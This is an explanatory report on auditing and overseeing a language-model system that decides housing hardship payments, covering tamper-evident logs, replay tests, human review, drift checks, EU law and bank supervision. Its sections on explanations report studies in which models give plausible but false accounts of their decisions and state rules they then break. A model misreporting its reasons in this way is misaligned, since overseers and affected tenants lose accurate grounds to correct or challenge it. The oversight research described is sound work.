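Lifecycle coverage means recording the steps around the action, such as retries and approvals. Suppose the model first refuses a tenant because of a missing bank statement, the department's software blocks that refusal, and the model then refuses her for another reason. If the log contains only the second answer, the case looks like an ordinary refusal. An auditor who saw both answers would want to know whether the second reason was genuine.

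Policy checkability means that someone can determine from the record whether the system complied with a rule. Nian and colleagues allow three results: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the record leaves the matter undecidable. They prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can decide from the record whether the system complied. The department's third rule forbids refusing a request while a document is missing, unless the department has asked for the document and waited 14 days. If the software does not store the date on which the department asked, compliance is undecidable for every refusal made while a document was missing, however much else the software logs. The department can avoid this by going through its rules before launch and listing the fields that each one needs.

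This condition covers only rules that a machine can check. On questions of judgement, such as whether Mr Pratt's setback was temporary, even a perfect record only gives the panel evidence to consider.

To attribute responsibility for an action, an auditor needs to know the whole chain of people and components behind it. The last link is usually the easiest to record. In Mr Pratt's case, that is the officer who pressed "confirm", but the auditor also needs to know who approved version 12 and which component wrote the summary.

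Evidence integrity means that nobody can alter the record unnoticed. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels. At level 0, anyone with access to the database can change an entry. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 adds a hash chain. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data, and even a small change to the data produces a different string. Each record's hash also takes in the one before it:

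hash<sub>n</sub> = H(record<sub>n</sub>, hash<sub>n−1</sub>)

If somebody edits Mr Pratt's record in May, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later link. At level 3 the system also digitally signs the entries, so an outsider can verify them without the department's software. An insider who controlled the whole database could still recalculate a plain chain from March onwards. To prevent this, the department could send the latest hash to the council's audit committee every evening. None of this protects against an entry that was wrong when the software wrote it.

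Keeping such records need not slow a system down much. Nian and colleagues tested a tool that checks each action before it happens and writes a signed, chained record of it. The tool added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, a delay too short for a tenant to notice. However, the evidence comes from their own tools, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system that meets all five conditions.

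### A refusal with a gap in its record

Ms Reed, the care assistant whose employer confirmed that she would return to full hours in September, also receives a refusal. The panel has already ruled out a refusal in her case, so the decision is a failure. Her record contains her letter, the instructions, the model version and the output, but it gives only the number of her attachments and omits their text.

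The employer's letter was at the back of her file. Perhaps the upload software cut the file off after ten pages and the model never received the letter, or the model received it and gave it too little weight. In the first case, the department should repair the software and look for other tenants with long files. In the second, it should change the instructions or the model. The system's stated reason, "no evidence that income will recover", fits both explanations.

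The auditor can resubmit the complete file repeatedly. If the system grants the payment in nine runs out of ten, a missing letter becomes the more likely explanation for the original refusal, but the system may also have had the letter and refused anyway, as it did in the other run. The department can still pay Ms Reed, since the decision was wrong in either case, but without the missing text it can't tell which happened, so it doesn't know which other people to look for.

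Reconstructing events without logs works poorly, even when the system has been specially prepared for it. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each of several agents writes, so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote what. When all identifiers were removed, the method attributed text to the right agent 21–24% of the time, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives.

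### Replaying a decision and explaining it

With a complete record, the auditor can rerun a decision many times using the stored input, instructions and settings, and count how often each outcome occurs, provided that the provider still offers the same model version. If Mr Pratt's file leads to a refusal in 24 out of 30 runs and a referral in the other six, his refusal was the system's usual answer.

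To explain the refusal, the auditor has to find out what would have changed it, and the frequency alone does not show that. Suppose the auditor removes the sentence about recurring arrears from the instructions, runs the file another 30 times and gets two refusals instead of 24. That sentence was then a cause of the refusal, because almost nothing else differed between the two sets of runs. If the number had stayed at 24, the auditor would have had to test another possible cause.

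Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of investigation in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. Their program looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's answers, makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, and collects a new set of answers after each edit. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code that produces random numbers because of the names of the code's two inputs. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers when the inputs were named "max" and "min", and in one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

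At 5p a run, testing 5 to 15 edits with 30 runs each would cost the housing department between £7.50 and £22.50. The department can afford that for a disputed refusal, but it has to run the tests before the provider retires the model.

### Documents about the system

Records of single decisions cannot replace documents about the whole system, which set out its purpose, the cases it should not handle, its test results and its known failures. For example, 40,000 decision records would not show whether the department knew in January that its system mishandled tenants who had lost a second earner. To find that out, an auditor would need to know what the test report contained and who received it.

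Nian and colleagues point out that *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* covers events in the life of a model, such as its fine-tuning and deployment, but not the separate steps a system takes on a case. The department needs records of both, and each decision record should include the version numbers of the system documents in force at the time. An auditor who finds a failure can then check whether it was already on the list of known failures.

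### Privacy and retention

The records are cheap to store. If each one is two megabytes, a year's requests take up 80 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The main drawback of keeping them is the harm a leak would do, because the letters describe illnesses, debts and violence, and many concern people who never applied for anything, such as Mr Pratt's former partner.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full records conflict with data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs. They suggest redaction, restricted access and cryptographic methods, but do not show which would leave enough evidence for an audit. Redaction may remove details that affected the decision. If the department deletes the tenant's name from the stored input, nobody can later test whether the name mattered.

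Time limits are probably more useful. Suppose tenants have 12 months to complain. The department could keep the full record for 15 months, let only a few named staff open it, and log each time they do. It would then delete the letter and keep the decision, the version numbers, a few coded facts and the hash of each document. If a tenant produces a copy of her letter three years later, the department can hash the copy to check whether it is the one the system received. The auditor may need a random sample of full records for longer, to test a new model on old cases, and the department should set the size of that sample in advance.

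### Whether the system's own explanation is evidence

The record includes the reason the system gave for refusing Mr Pratt. Posner warned that such reasons may not be what produced the decision, and the model's internal workings contain no readable account to compare them with.

Researchers therefore often test an explanation by how useful it is for prediction. An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it helps someone predict what the system would decide in a changed version of the case. If the system's stated reason for refusing Mr Pratt is that his arrears would build up again, a reader should expect a different answer once he has a second wage. If the system still refuses, the explanation has misled the reader.

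Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran the largest of four studies from 2026. They gave 18 models short profiles, for example of a patient who might have heart disease, and asked each model for a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. Another model then received a second profile that differed in one or two features and predicted the first model's answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

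gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that was achieved, so a rise from 70% to 79% is a gain of 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of profiles, the average gain for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped slightly more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, so they seem to contain some information that the other models lack.

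These averages hide bad cases. Depending on the model, 5–15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. The gain was 43% for predicting diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. But it swerved when the men and women changed places.

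Explanations may help people predict a model's behavior much less than they help other models do so. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference that could easily be chance with 700 predictions in each condition. However, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Model judges on the same kind of task improved by about 15 or 30 percentage points, depending on the judge. Officers in a housing department who read a fluent reason may likewise become surer of their view of the system without understanding it any better.

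The kind of explanation may matter too, though the evidence conflicts. In the January study, step-by-step reasoning written before the answer helped model judges no more than a justification written afterwards. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) found a large difference. The researchers asked three small models questions about Wikipedia passages and had GPT-5-mini predict the models' answers to further questions. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while justifications raised it by only 2.8 to 4.5.

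Much of that advantage came from information about the passage. When the predictor used one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers, it still did much better than with no reasoning. For example, reasoning from a Llama model added 24 points for predicting that model's own answers and an average of 18 for predicting the others'. Good reasoning about a hardship file might likewise help an officer understand the file more than it helps them understand the system.

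The June study also tested an explanation that the model did not write. A program altered parts of the passage to find which sentence most affected the answer, then put that sentence into a fixed template. This explanation added 10 to 17 points. When a language model rewrote the same kind of finding in more fluent prose, the gain fell to about two points. The department could similarly quote, word for word, the sentence in a tenant's letter that most affected the decision.

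In August, Karvonen and colleagues found that a model's ordinary self-explanations did not help any of five predicting models. They used open-ended prompts, mostly from real conversations, on which the model had done something unexpected. After extra training in explaining themselves, models gave confident, specific accounts that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. Three tools that read a model's internal activity also failed to improve predictions, although all three had succeeded in earlier work on models with deliberately implanted quirks.

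A model can give a plausible but wrong explanation of its decision. In a test by Karvonen and colleagues, a Qwen model had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, citing the show's popularity in its reasoning. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only four of 30 answers. In another test, a user's stated opinion had changed two Qwen models' verdicts on personal disputes. When asked why they had reached those verdicts, the untrained models mentioned the user's opinion in at most 1% of cases.

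Karvonen and colleagues suggest that differences between the tasks may explain why their results conflict with those of Mayne and colleagues. A profile with ten labelled features leaves few possible reasons for an answer, whereas a long prompt contains many. Unusual behaviour is also harder to explain than ordinary behaviour. Hardship files, which contain a few figures and a free-form letter, fall between the profile and the long prompt. Disputed refusals, the decisions people most want explained, probably resemble the unusual cases more.

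The department can measure the benefit on its own files. Suppose officers predict the system's decisions on 200 altered files with 84% accuracy, and a comparable group who also read the system's reasons for the original decisions reaches 87%. The formula above gives a gain of 3/16, or 19%. But if chance limits any forecaster to 90%, the gain is 3/6, or half of the achievable improvement. The auditor should report both figures and count the files on which the reasons turned correct predictions into wrong ones.

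### Stating a rule and following it

An explanation may also cite a rule that the system does not follow. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Follow the Norm* that a model's statement of a moral rule does not predict whether it will follow the rule when it has a goal to pursue. So if the system writes that it never refuses tenants while a document is missing, this may not be a sign that it complies.

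Researchers gave each of three models with 9 to 12 billion parameters extra training, either on everyday rules about fairness and cheating or on reversed versions of those rules. The models then stated a rule and chose an action in 1,819 test situations. In the unmodified Llama model, the action did not match the rule in 1.4% of answers. This rose to 18% after training on the reversed rules and 25% after training on the everyday rules.

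The gap was small before the model was modified, and the training meant to make Llama follow norms widened it most. These figures are uncertain because the two models used to judge the answers agreed only weakly on whether a rule and an action matched (a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Larger models may behave differently. The result still matters to a department whose provider has fine-tuned a small model on the department's policy, since the system might quote the policy but depart from it in a quarter of cases.

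*Reading the Room* (2026) found a related gap in agents that had to learn a community's norm by watching its members. Even agents that described the norm correctly still copied members' irrelevant habits. For example, if the norm was to use a smiley face in every reply, an agent might also copy one member's habit of writing in lower case.

For the hardship system, this is another reason to check compliance against the stored dates and decisions instead of the system's assurances.

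### Uses of an explanation

An explanation is still worth storing, because the auditor can treat it as a suggestion about the cause and test it by changing the file. Mr Pratt's record mentions recurring arrears, which led the auditor to the right sentence in the instructions. An explanation can also expose errors directly. If it refers to a payslip that is not in the stored input, the system invented the payslip, whatever the true cause of the decision.

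Nguyen and colleagues also propose treating explanations as testimony. A tribunal cannot inspect an official's mind, so it judges the reasons the official gives for a decision. If the department sends Mr Pratt a letter that includes the system's reason, he can argue that the reason is bad under the department's own policy, and the department has to defend it or withdraw the refusal. This works even if the reason had no effect on the decision. But the comparison has limits, because a tribunal can question an official and punish a lie. Nguyen and colleagues also found that models trained on the reversed rules gave the most explicit and consistent justifications for breaking them, so a well-argued reason is not evidence of a good decision.

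The auditor should not use an explanation as proof of what caused a decision, or as proof that the system followed a rule. The auditor should still run the paired tests when an explanation is favourable, because if a system treats tenants differently based on their names, its explanation is unlikely to show this.

### Legal duties

The invented department pays in pounds, so EU law does not apply to it, but a similar one in Dublin or Vienna would have duties under two EU laws.

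The EU's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential assistance. The provider of such a system must write technical documentation covering its purpose, design, testing and limits, and must build it to log events automatically. The deployer must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. For most systems the Act does not list the fields a log must contain, so a compliant log could still lack the letter as the model received it. Six months may also be too short. If Mr Pratt complained in November about a refusal in March, the department could already have deleted his log.

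These duties do not apply yet. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to fixed dates, replacing an earlier plan to tie the start to how ready the Commission judged the supporting measures to be. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

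According to Modulos, a company that sells AI governance software, high-risk systems on the market before the new dates are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Providers and deployers may well disagree about whether replacing the underlying model is a significant design change.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained what this means in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), usually known as the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too low. An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet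 had not given her enough information about the assessment, and the question of what information she was entitled to went to the CJEU.

The CJEU held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the Court as requiring an account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that a firm might instead tell the person to what extent different data about her would have led to a different result.

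The words "actually applied" make it risky to send tenants only the model's own reason, since that reason may have played no part in the decision. The suggestion about different data describes the kind of test that Karvonen and colleagues run. The department could tell Mr Pratt that the system refused his file in 24 of 30 runs, and that it granted the payment in 27 of 30 with his income set to £1,900. He could check those figures against his own circumstances and dispute them.

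The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, and refusing a hardship payment would probably count. The right may still apply when an officer signs the decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, another law firm's note, describes a 2023 CJEU ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court treated an automated score as a decision in its own right if the company using the score "draws strongly" on it. A court might reason similarly about an officer who confirms nearly everything the system proposes.

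### When the provider holds the evidence

The department has to explain the refusal, but the provider holds part of the evidence. The provider reported the version name in Mr Pratt's record, and the department cannot check it. The department also cannot tell from its own records whether a safety filter removed a paragraph of his letter after it left the department's computers. Nian and colleagues expect this to be normal where several companies each hold part of the record, and they list combining such parts into one verdict as an unsolved problem.

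A provider may also refuse to help on the ground that the details are trade secrets. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment limits that defence. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the person affected is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles, though not to the algorithm, and a court can examine material in private if the provider claims it contains trade secrets. But if the provider deletes its logs after 30 days, a judge hearing the case months later will have none to examine, and their absence may affect who is liable.

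The department therefore has to settle this in the contract, which should require the provider to report the exact model version with every answer, flag anything a filter blocked or changed, keep its own logs for as long as the department keeps its records, and open those logs to an auditor or court. Before signing, the department could ask each bidder to complete the Auditability Card that Nian and colleagues propose. The card has six questions, one for each of the five conditions and one about what happens when logs are missing.

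The department can also produce some evidence itself while the model is still available. On the day of each refusal, the software could run the model ten times on the unchanged file and ten times on each of five altered versions, and store the results. At 5p a run, this costs £3 a refusal, or £18,000 a year for 6,000 refusals. If that is too much, the department could run the tests only for tenants who ask for an explanation, but some may ask after the model is no longer available.

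## Overseeing decisions once the system is in use

Once the hardship system is deciding real requests, the department has to catch individual failures in time to help the tenant, estimate how often the system is failing now, and notice when something has changed. An officer who checks one set of files each week would not do all three jobs well, because each job needs different files.

### Choosing which decisions to review

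Suppose 40 of the year's 40,000 decisions are serious failures. If officers review a random 5% of the decisions, or 2,000 files, they will come across two of the 40 on average.

Officers can find far more failures by starting with doubtful files, such as those where two runs of the system disagree or a second model reaches a different decision, than by picking files at random. Suppose the system fails on 40 of 40,000 files, and the 4,000 most doubtful files contain 60% of those failures. Officers who review all 4,000 will find 24 failures, or one in every 167 files, compared with an average of one in every 1,000 if they picked at random.

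But officers cannot tell from the doubtful files how often the system fails. If the failure rate among them (24 in 4,000, or 0.6%) applied to all requests, there would be 240 failures a year, six times the true number. Only the random sample gives an unbiased rate. Two failures in 2,000 files is 0.1%, or 40 a year, but from a sample that size officers could conclude only that the yearly number was probably between 5 and 145.

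The department can get a better estimate by combining the two reviews. It counts the failures in the doubtful pile, then adds 20 times the number of failures in the random sample that were outside that pile. This estimate is still unbiased, and its typical error falls from about 28 failures to about 17. About 200 files will be in both reviews, so officers read 5,800 in total. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 1,900 hours, slightly more than one full-time job.

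All these figures assume that the reviewer recognises every failure. If she notices half, she will find 12 in the doubtful files and one in the random sample, and the department will estimate 20 failures a year from that sample instead of 40. The department can measure how many she misses by planting 40 files with decisions that the panel has already ruled out, while the software keeps these decisions from reaching tenants. If she catches 20, the department can double its estimate, though with so few planted files her true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. If the planted failures are easier to spot than real ones, the test will overstate the share she catches.

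A reviewer's rate of agreement with the system cannot replace this test. A perfect reviewer who changed only the 24 failures among the doubtful files would confirm 99.4% of the decisions, and someone who pressed "confirm" every time would confirm 100%.

### How well people correct a system

Experiments suggest that people who see a system's recommendation often stop judging independently. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job candidates in 1,526 simulated hiring rounds. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three people to interview. They compared White men with men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic) who had work histories of similar quality. Some rounds had no AI recommendations, some had even-handed ones, and some had recommendations that favoured one group.

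*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) reports that participants chose White and other candidates equally often when they received no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When the simulated AI was severely biased, participants followed its picks about 90% of the time. Hiring experience made no difference, and in some conditions even people who thought the recommendations were poor followed the bias. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand made participants 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

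The experiment shows why reviewing one case at a time can miss a bias. Each choice was defensible, and the pattern emerged only when Wilson and colleagues counted many choices. A housing officer could likewise overlook a preference for tenants who write fluently, so the auditor still needs paired tests. Since the candidates in the experiment were about equally good, it does not show how often people would catch an obvious mistake.

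Professionals did not reliably correct a biased system either. In a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. This figure can't be compared with the 90% in the American experiment, because that came from rounds where the AI recommended only one group.

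Gaudeul's team found that a discriminatory AI swayed the professionals, who also overrode a fair AI to suit their own discriminatory preferences. The fair AI still reduced gender bias. According to the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), the professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which suggests that they needed clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

### Whether review does more than lend legitimacy

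Some critics think human review mainly makes automated decisions look legitimate. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) argues that the reviewer often appears only at the end, after others have chosen the system's goals and data. Many troubling outcomes occur when a system works as its designers intended, so a reviewer who corrects the outputs leaves the cause in place. Santoro uses the term "oversight fallacy" for the belief that such review secures accountability.

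An officer who changed Mr Pratt's refusal to a referral, for example, would have helped him, but the faulty instruction behind the refusal would still have applied to the next tenant. People might also have blamed the officer for the decision because the officer had signed it.

This objection has less force if corrections reach someone who can change the system. In *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), the UK's bank regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, expects a bank that keeps adjusting a model's output for the same weakness to consider whether the design is at fault. The housing department could have officers choose a reason from a short list whenever they change a decision, and examine the system's instructions if the same reason comes up five times in a month.

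Reviewers also need to be able to judge the cases. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a framework on generative AI for its examiners. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, the OCC wants reviewers to have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or halt a system's actions, and warns that clicking a button may not be meaningful oversight. For the hardship system, this means four conditions that the department can check.

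The reviewer needs enough time for each file, and the software can log how long she has each one open, leaving out breaks. If she confirms 60 files in a seven-hour day, she spends an average of seven minutes on each, compared with the panel's 20. How many of the planted failures she catches will show whether seven minutes is enough.

The reviewer also needs the authority to disagree with the system. If changing a decision takes a page of justification and confirming it takes one click, she will soon learn to confirm. The department can count how often managers reverse her changes, then ask the panel to judge a sample of those cases without knowing who decided what. She has too little authority if the panel usually agrees with her, and may need more training if it usually agrees with the managers.

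The reviewer needs information that does not come from the system, above all the tenant's own letter, because a summary can omit the decisive fact, as Mr Pratt's did. The department can check whether reviewers use the letters by planting files whose summaries omit a decisive fact. A reviewer who reads the letters will catch these omissions.

Finally, she should record her own decision before the software shows her the system's. In the hiring experiment, participants who chose without recommendations showed no preference for either group. That is encouraging, but Wilson and colleagues did not test people who judged first and then saw the AI's choice. The department can test this by planting 80 failures and, in a random half of them, hiding the system's decision until she has recorded her own. If she catches 30 of the 40 where she judged first and 20 of the other 40, seeing the system's decision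 first is causing her to miss a quarter of the failures.

A blind judgement still reflects any prejudices the reviewer has. The European professionals overrode a fair AI to suit their own preferences, so the department should also check whether its officers change grants to refusals more often for some groups of tenants than for others.

### Checking whether the system has changed

Random reviews are too slow to reveal most changes. Officers review about 167 random files a month and find a serious failure about once every six months. If the failure rate tripled, they would still find none in 61% of months.

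The department can detect changes in the system much sooner by rerunning a fixed set of files on a schedule. It might use the auditor's 200 files, 160 of them stable and 40 unstable. Every Monday the software submits each file once, which costs £10 at 5p a run. If one of the 160 stable files gets a different decision, the software runs it ten more times. If the new decision keeps coming up, something in the system has changed.

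The 40 unstable files need a different test, because their decisions vary even when the system hasn't changed. If each has an even chance of a grant, about 20 will get one each week. A count of 10 or fewer, or 30 or more, would occur by chance about once in nine years of weekly testing, so it should set off an alarm.

The department should compare each result with the original runs, not with the previous week's. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/23* (2023), a policy statement published with the principles, warns that small changes can add up to a material one that nobody has tested. If the decision on one more of the stable files changes each month, no single month looks alarming, but after a year the system decides 12 of the 200 files differently, which corresponds to 2,400 requests a year.

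The panel should also decide the fixed files, so that the department can tell whether a change is an improvement. The people who write the instructions should not see these files. The software has to move the dates in the files forward each week, or a payslip from March will look out of date by November and cause a false alarm.

The department can count new requests each week by type, such as those from people on irregular contracts, and track the refusal rate, because the fixed files cannot show whether different people are applying. If refusals rise from 15% to 22% of requests while decisions on the fixed files stay the same, the change is probably in the requests rather than the system.

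### Changes that should trigger a new audit

Some changes should lead to a new audit without waiting for an alarm:

| Change | How the department learns of it | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, settings or filters | The provider's notice, the version name in each record, or the Monday check | Run last month's requests through the old and new versions |
| Instructions | The department's own version numbers | The same comparison, before the new instructions go live |
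| Data sources, such as a new rent-account system | The IT team's list of planned changes | Look up 200 tenants in both sources and compare the facts |
| Applicant population | Weekly counts of requests by type | Have the panel judge a random sample of the new kind of case |
| Purpose, such as deciding requests for lower rent | The manager who proposes the new use | Treat it as a new system |

The department depends on the provider for some of this information. The OCC's framework encourages banks to consider whether their vendors must give advance notice of material changes, and the department can require the same notice in its contract.

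If every edit to the instructions required a full audit, the department would either stop improving them or stop reporting the edits. The UK regulator expects the depth of a review to match the importance of the change. For material changes, it also expects banks to compare the model's output before and after the change with actual outcomes.

Before an edit goes live, the department can run last month's roughly 3,300 requests through the new version for about £165. If about 330 decisions differ, as expected from the 10% flip rate, and the panel finds nothing wrong in a sample of them, the department can record the edit and start using the new version. If 500 differ, it should order a new audit first. It should also order an audit every year or two even when nothing seems to have changed, because its own checks may have missed something.

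### What appeals reveal

Appeals can expose failures that nobody thought to test for, as Mr Pratt's did. Whenever an appeal succeeds, the department should therefore correct the decision and search for similar cases.

A successful appeal does not always mean the system failed. If a tenant sends a payslip that she left out the first time, the original refusal may have been right given the evidence available. The officer who decides the appeal should record whether the result changed because of new evidence or because the system had misjudged the old evidence.

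The number of appeals is a poor guide to the number of failures, because some people are much less able to appeal than others. Suppose all 40 serious failures are wrong refusals, and half of them affect tenants writing in a second language. If 10% of those tenants appeal and 50% of the others do, the department receives two appeals from the first group and ten from the second, and doesn't hear from the remaining 28 tenants. People writing in a second language would then account for a sixth of the appeals but half of the failures.

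People rarely appeal against a decision in their favour, so appeals will not reveal that the system is granting payments to tenants who cannot afford the rent afterwards. Appeals also arrive months late, and their number may fall only because an advice centre has closed.

To find out what the appeals miss, officers can review 200 random refusals that nobody challenged and compare the failure rates between groups. They should also contact some of these tenants, since a tenant may know that the system misread her letter when an officer reading it cannot tell. Explaining in plain language how to appeal and letting tenants appeal by telephone would make future appeals more representative.

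### When to suspend the system

The department should decide before launch what would make it suspend the system, because managers with a queue of tenants waiting will be reluctant to switch it off. It might choose these grounds:

1. In the Monday check, the system keeps refusing a tenant for whom the panel has ruled out refusal.
2. In one quarter, officers find three serious failures among the 500 files they review at random.
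3. The model version changes without notice.
4. The software stops storing complete decision records.
5. Officers fall more than two weeks behind with the doubtful files.

The second ground, finding three or more failures in a quarter, rarely causes a false alarm. At the current failure rate, officers would find that many by chance in about 1.4% of quarters. If the rate rose tenfold, they would find that many in 88% of quarters, but in 46% if they noticed only half of the failures. The department therefore cannot rely on the random review alone.

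A suspension can cover only part of what a system does. The UK regulator suggests that banks consider forbidding particular uses of a model when they find significant errors. The housing department could stop automatic refusals and let the system continue to grant and refer requests. Officers would then have roughly 115 extra requests to decide each week, which would take 38 hours, or about one person's working week. If the fault affected grants too, officers would have to take over all 36,000 requests that need judgement. That would take about seven people working for a year, so the department needs a plan for finding these staff.

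Software can respond faster than a committee. The OCC's framework mentions circuit breakers, which automatically stop a system that crosses a limit, because a system can do harm even when it is running normally in a technical sense. The hardship system refuses about 23 requests on a working day, so the software could hold back all further refusals once the day's total passes 45. Any officer on duty should be able to pause the system, but only the head of service should be able to approve a restart.

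The department then has to reopen the decisions that the fault may have affected. If last Monday's check was clean, the department can start with the 115 or so refusals since then, but with monthly checks there could be 500 to review.

### How bank supervisors deal with the same problem

Banks rely on models for many decisions, and their supervisors have published guidance on monitoring them. The UK principles, known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. The regulator expects a model to carry more risk if people find it difficult to anticipate its output from the input, or cannot easily reproduce its results, and both are true of the hardship system. In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and a third agency replaced their 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The two approaches differ considerably:

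| | UK, SS1/23 | US, April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Those with approval to use their own models to calculate capital requirements | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Output that counts | Numbers or qualitative results | Quantitative estimates |
| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Outside the scope |
| Force | The regulator expects firms to follow it and assess themselves every year | Supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it |
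| Poor performance | Consider restricting the model or forbidding some uses | Consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model |

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority deliberately defined "model" broadly, to include AI with qualitative output. The principles in its *SS1/23* (2023) apply "regardless of technology", so a UK bank within their scope that used a language model to decide borrowers' hardship requests would almost certainly have to apply them.

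The April guidance would not cover the same system at a US bank. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC says it left out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and that it plans to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says a bank's own governance should determine the controls for any system the guidance does not cover.

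The OCC's November framework partly fills this gap. The law firm Steptoe reports in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) that the agency recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or its behaviour changes with updates and prompts. But the framework is for examiners and creates no new requirements. Even before it appeared, US regulators were asking banks how they track and audit AI agents' decisions and how they would shut the agents down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

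UK banks have also found that older methods of control do not fit the newest systems. Participants at Bank of England roundtables (2026) said that tracing how inputs lead to outputs was no longer workable for complex models, and several wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring outcomes. Breeden and Woods of the Bank report in a letter to the Chancellor that most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, though firms that would have to follow such rules have an interest in saying so.

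The housing department could borrow much of this guidance, but it would have to change what counts as harm. The US agencies define model risk as adverse financial consequences, and the UK regulator is concerned mainly with a bank's finances, legal compliance and reputation. Wrongly refusing Mrs Dunn would save the department £1,400, at least at first, so the department has to count the harm to tenants when it sets limits for suspending the system.

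The department also has less evidence about outcomes than a lender. Under both sets of guidance, banks should compare a model's output with what happened later, such as whether borrowers repaid. The department can check whether tenants who received a grant were still paying their rent six months later. But it cannot learn from rent accounts what a grant would have done for the people it refused, so the department still needs the panel to judge those decisions.

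## Assigning responsibility for outcomes nobody foresaw

However well the department tests and monitors its system, some tenants will still be wrongly refused, and somebody has to answer for those refusals. Assigning blame is simple when a person was careless. The head of service, for example, would be to blame for the refusal Mr Pratt received if they had ignored a report that the system mishandled tenants who had lost a second wage. It is harder when everyone involved took reasonable care and the system still refused a tenant it should have helped.

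### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. People usually blame someone for a harm only if that person had some control over what happened and could have foreseen it. A programmer writes every instruction in an ordinary program and so meets both conditions. The maker of a learning machine only sets up the training, and neither the maker nor the operator can predict everything the machine will later do.

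Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, gives the example of a care home whose robots help elderly residents stand up, adjusting their pressure and speed to each person's preferences. One resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and for no discernible reason this combination makes the robot wrench his shoulders and wrists. Specialists in ageing and physical therapy had helped make the robots safe. Porter accepts that in cases like this, people may lack the control and knowledge that blame normally requires.

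*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. Many people contribute to a system, so it is hard to say whose work caused the harm. Developers dismiss bugs as unavoidable. People blame the computer as if it were a moral agent. Software companies own their products but disclaim liability for them. All four can occur with a program that follows simple rules, so some apparent responsibility gaps have nothing to do with unpredictability. For example, if nobody at the department will admit to approving version 12 of the instructions, the problem is poor record-keeping or evasion.

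### Answering without being to blame

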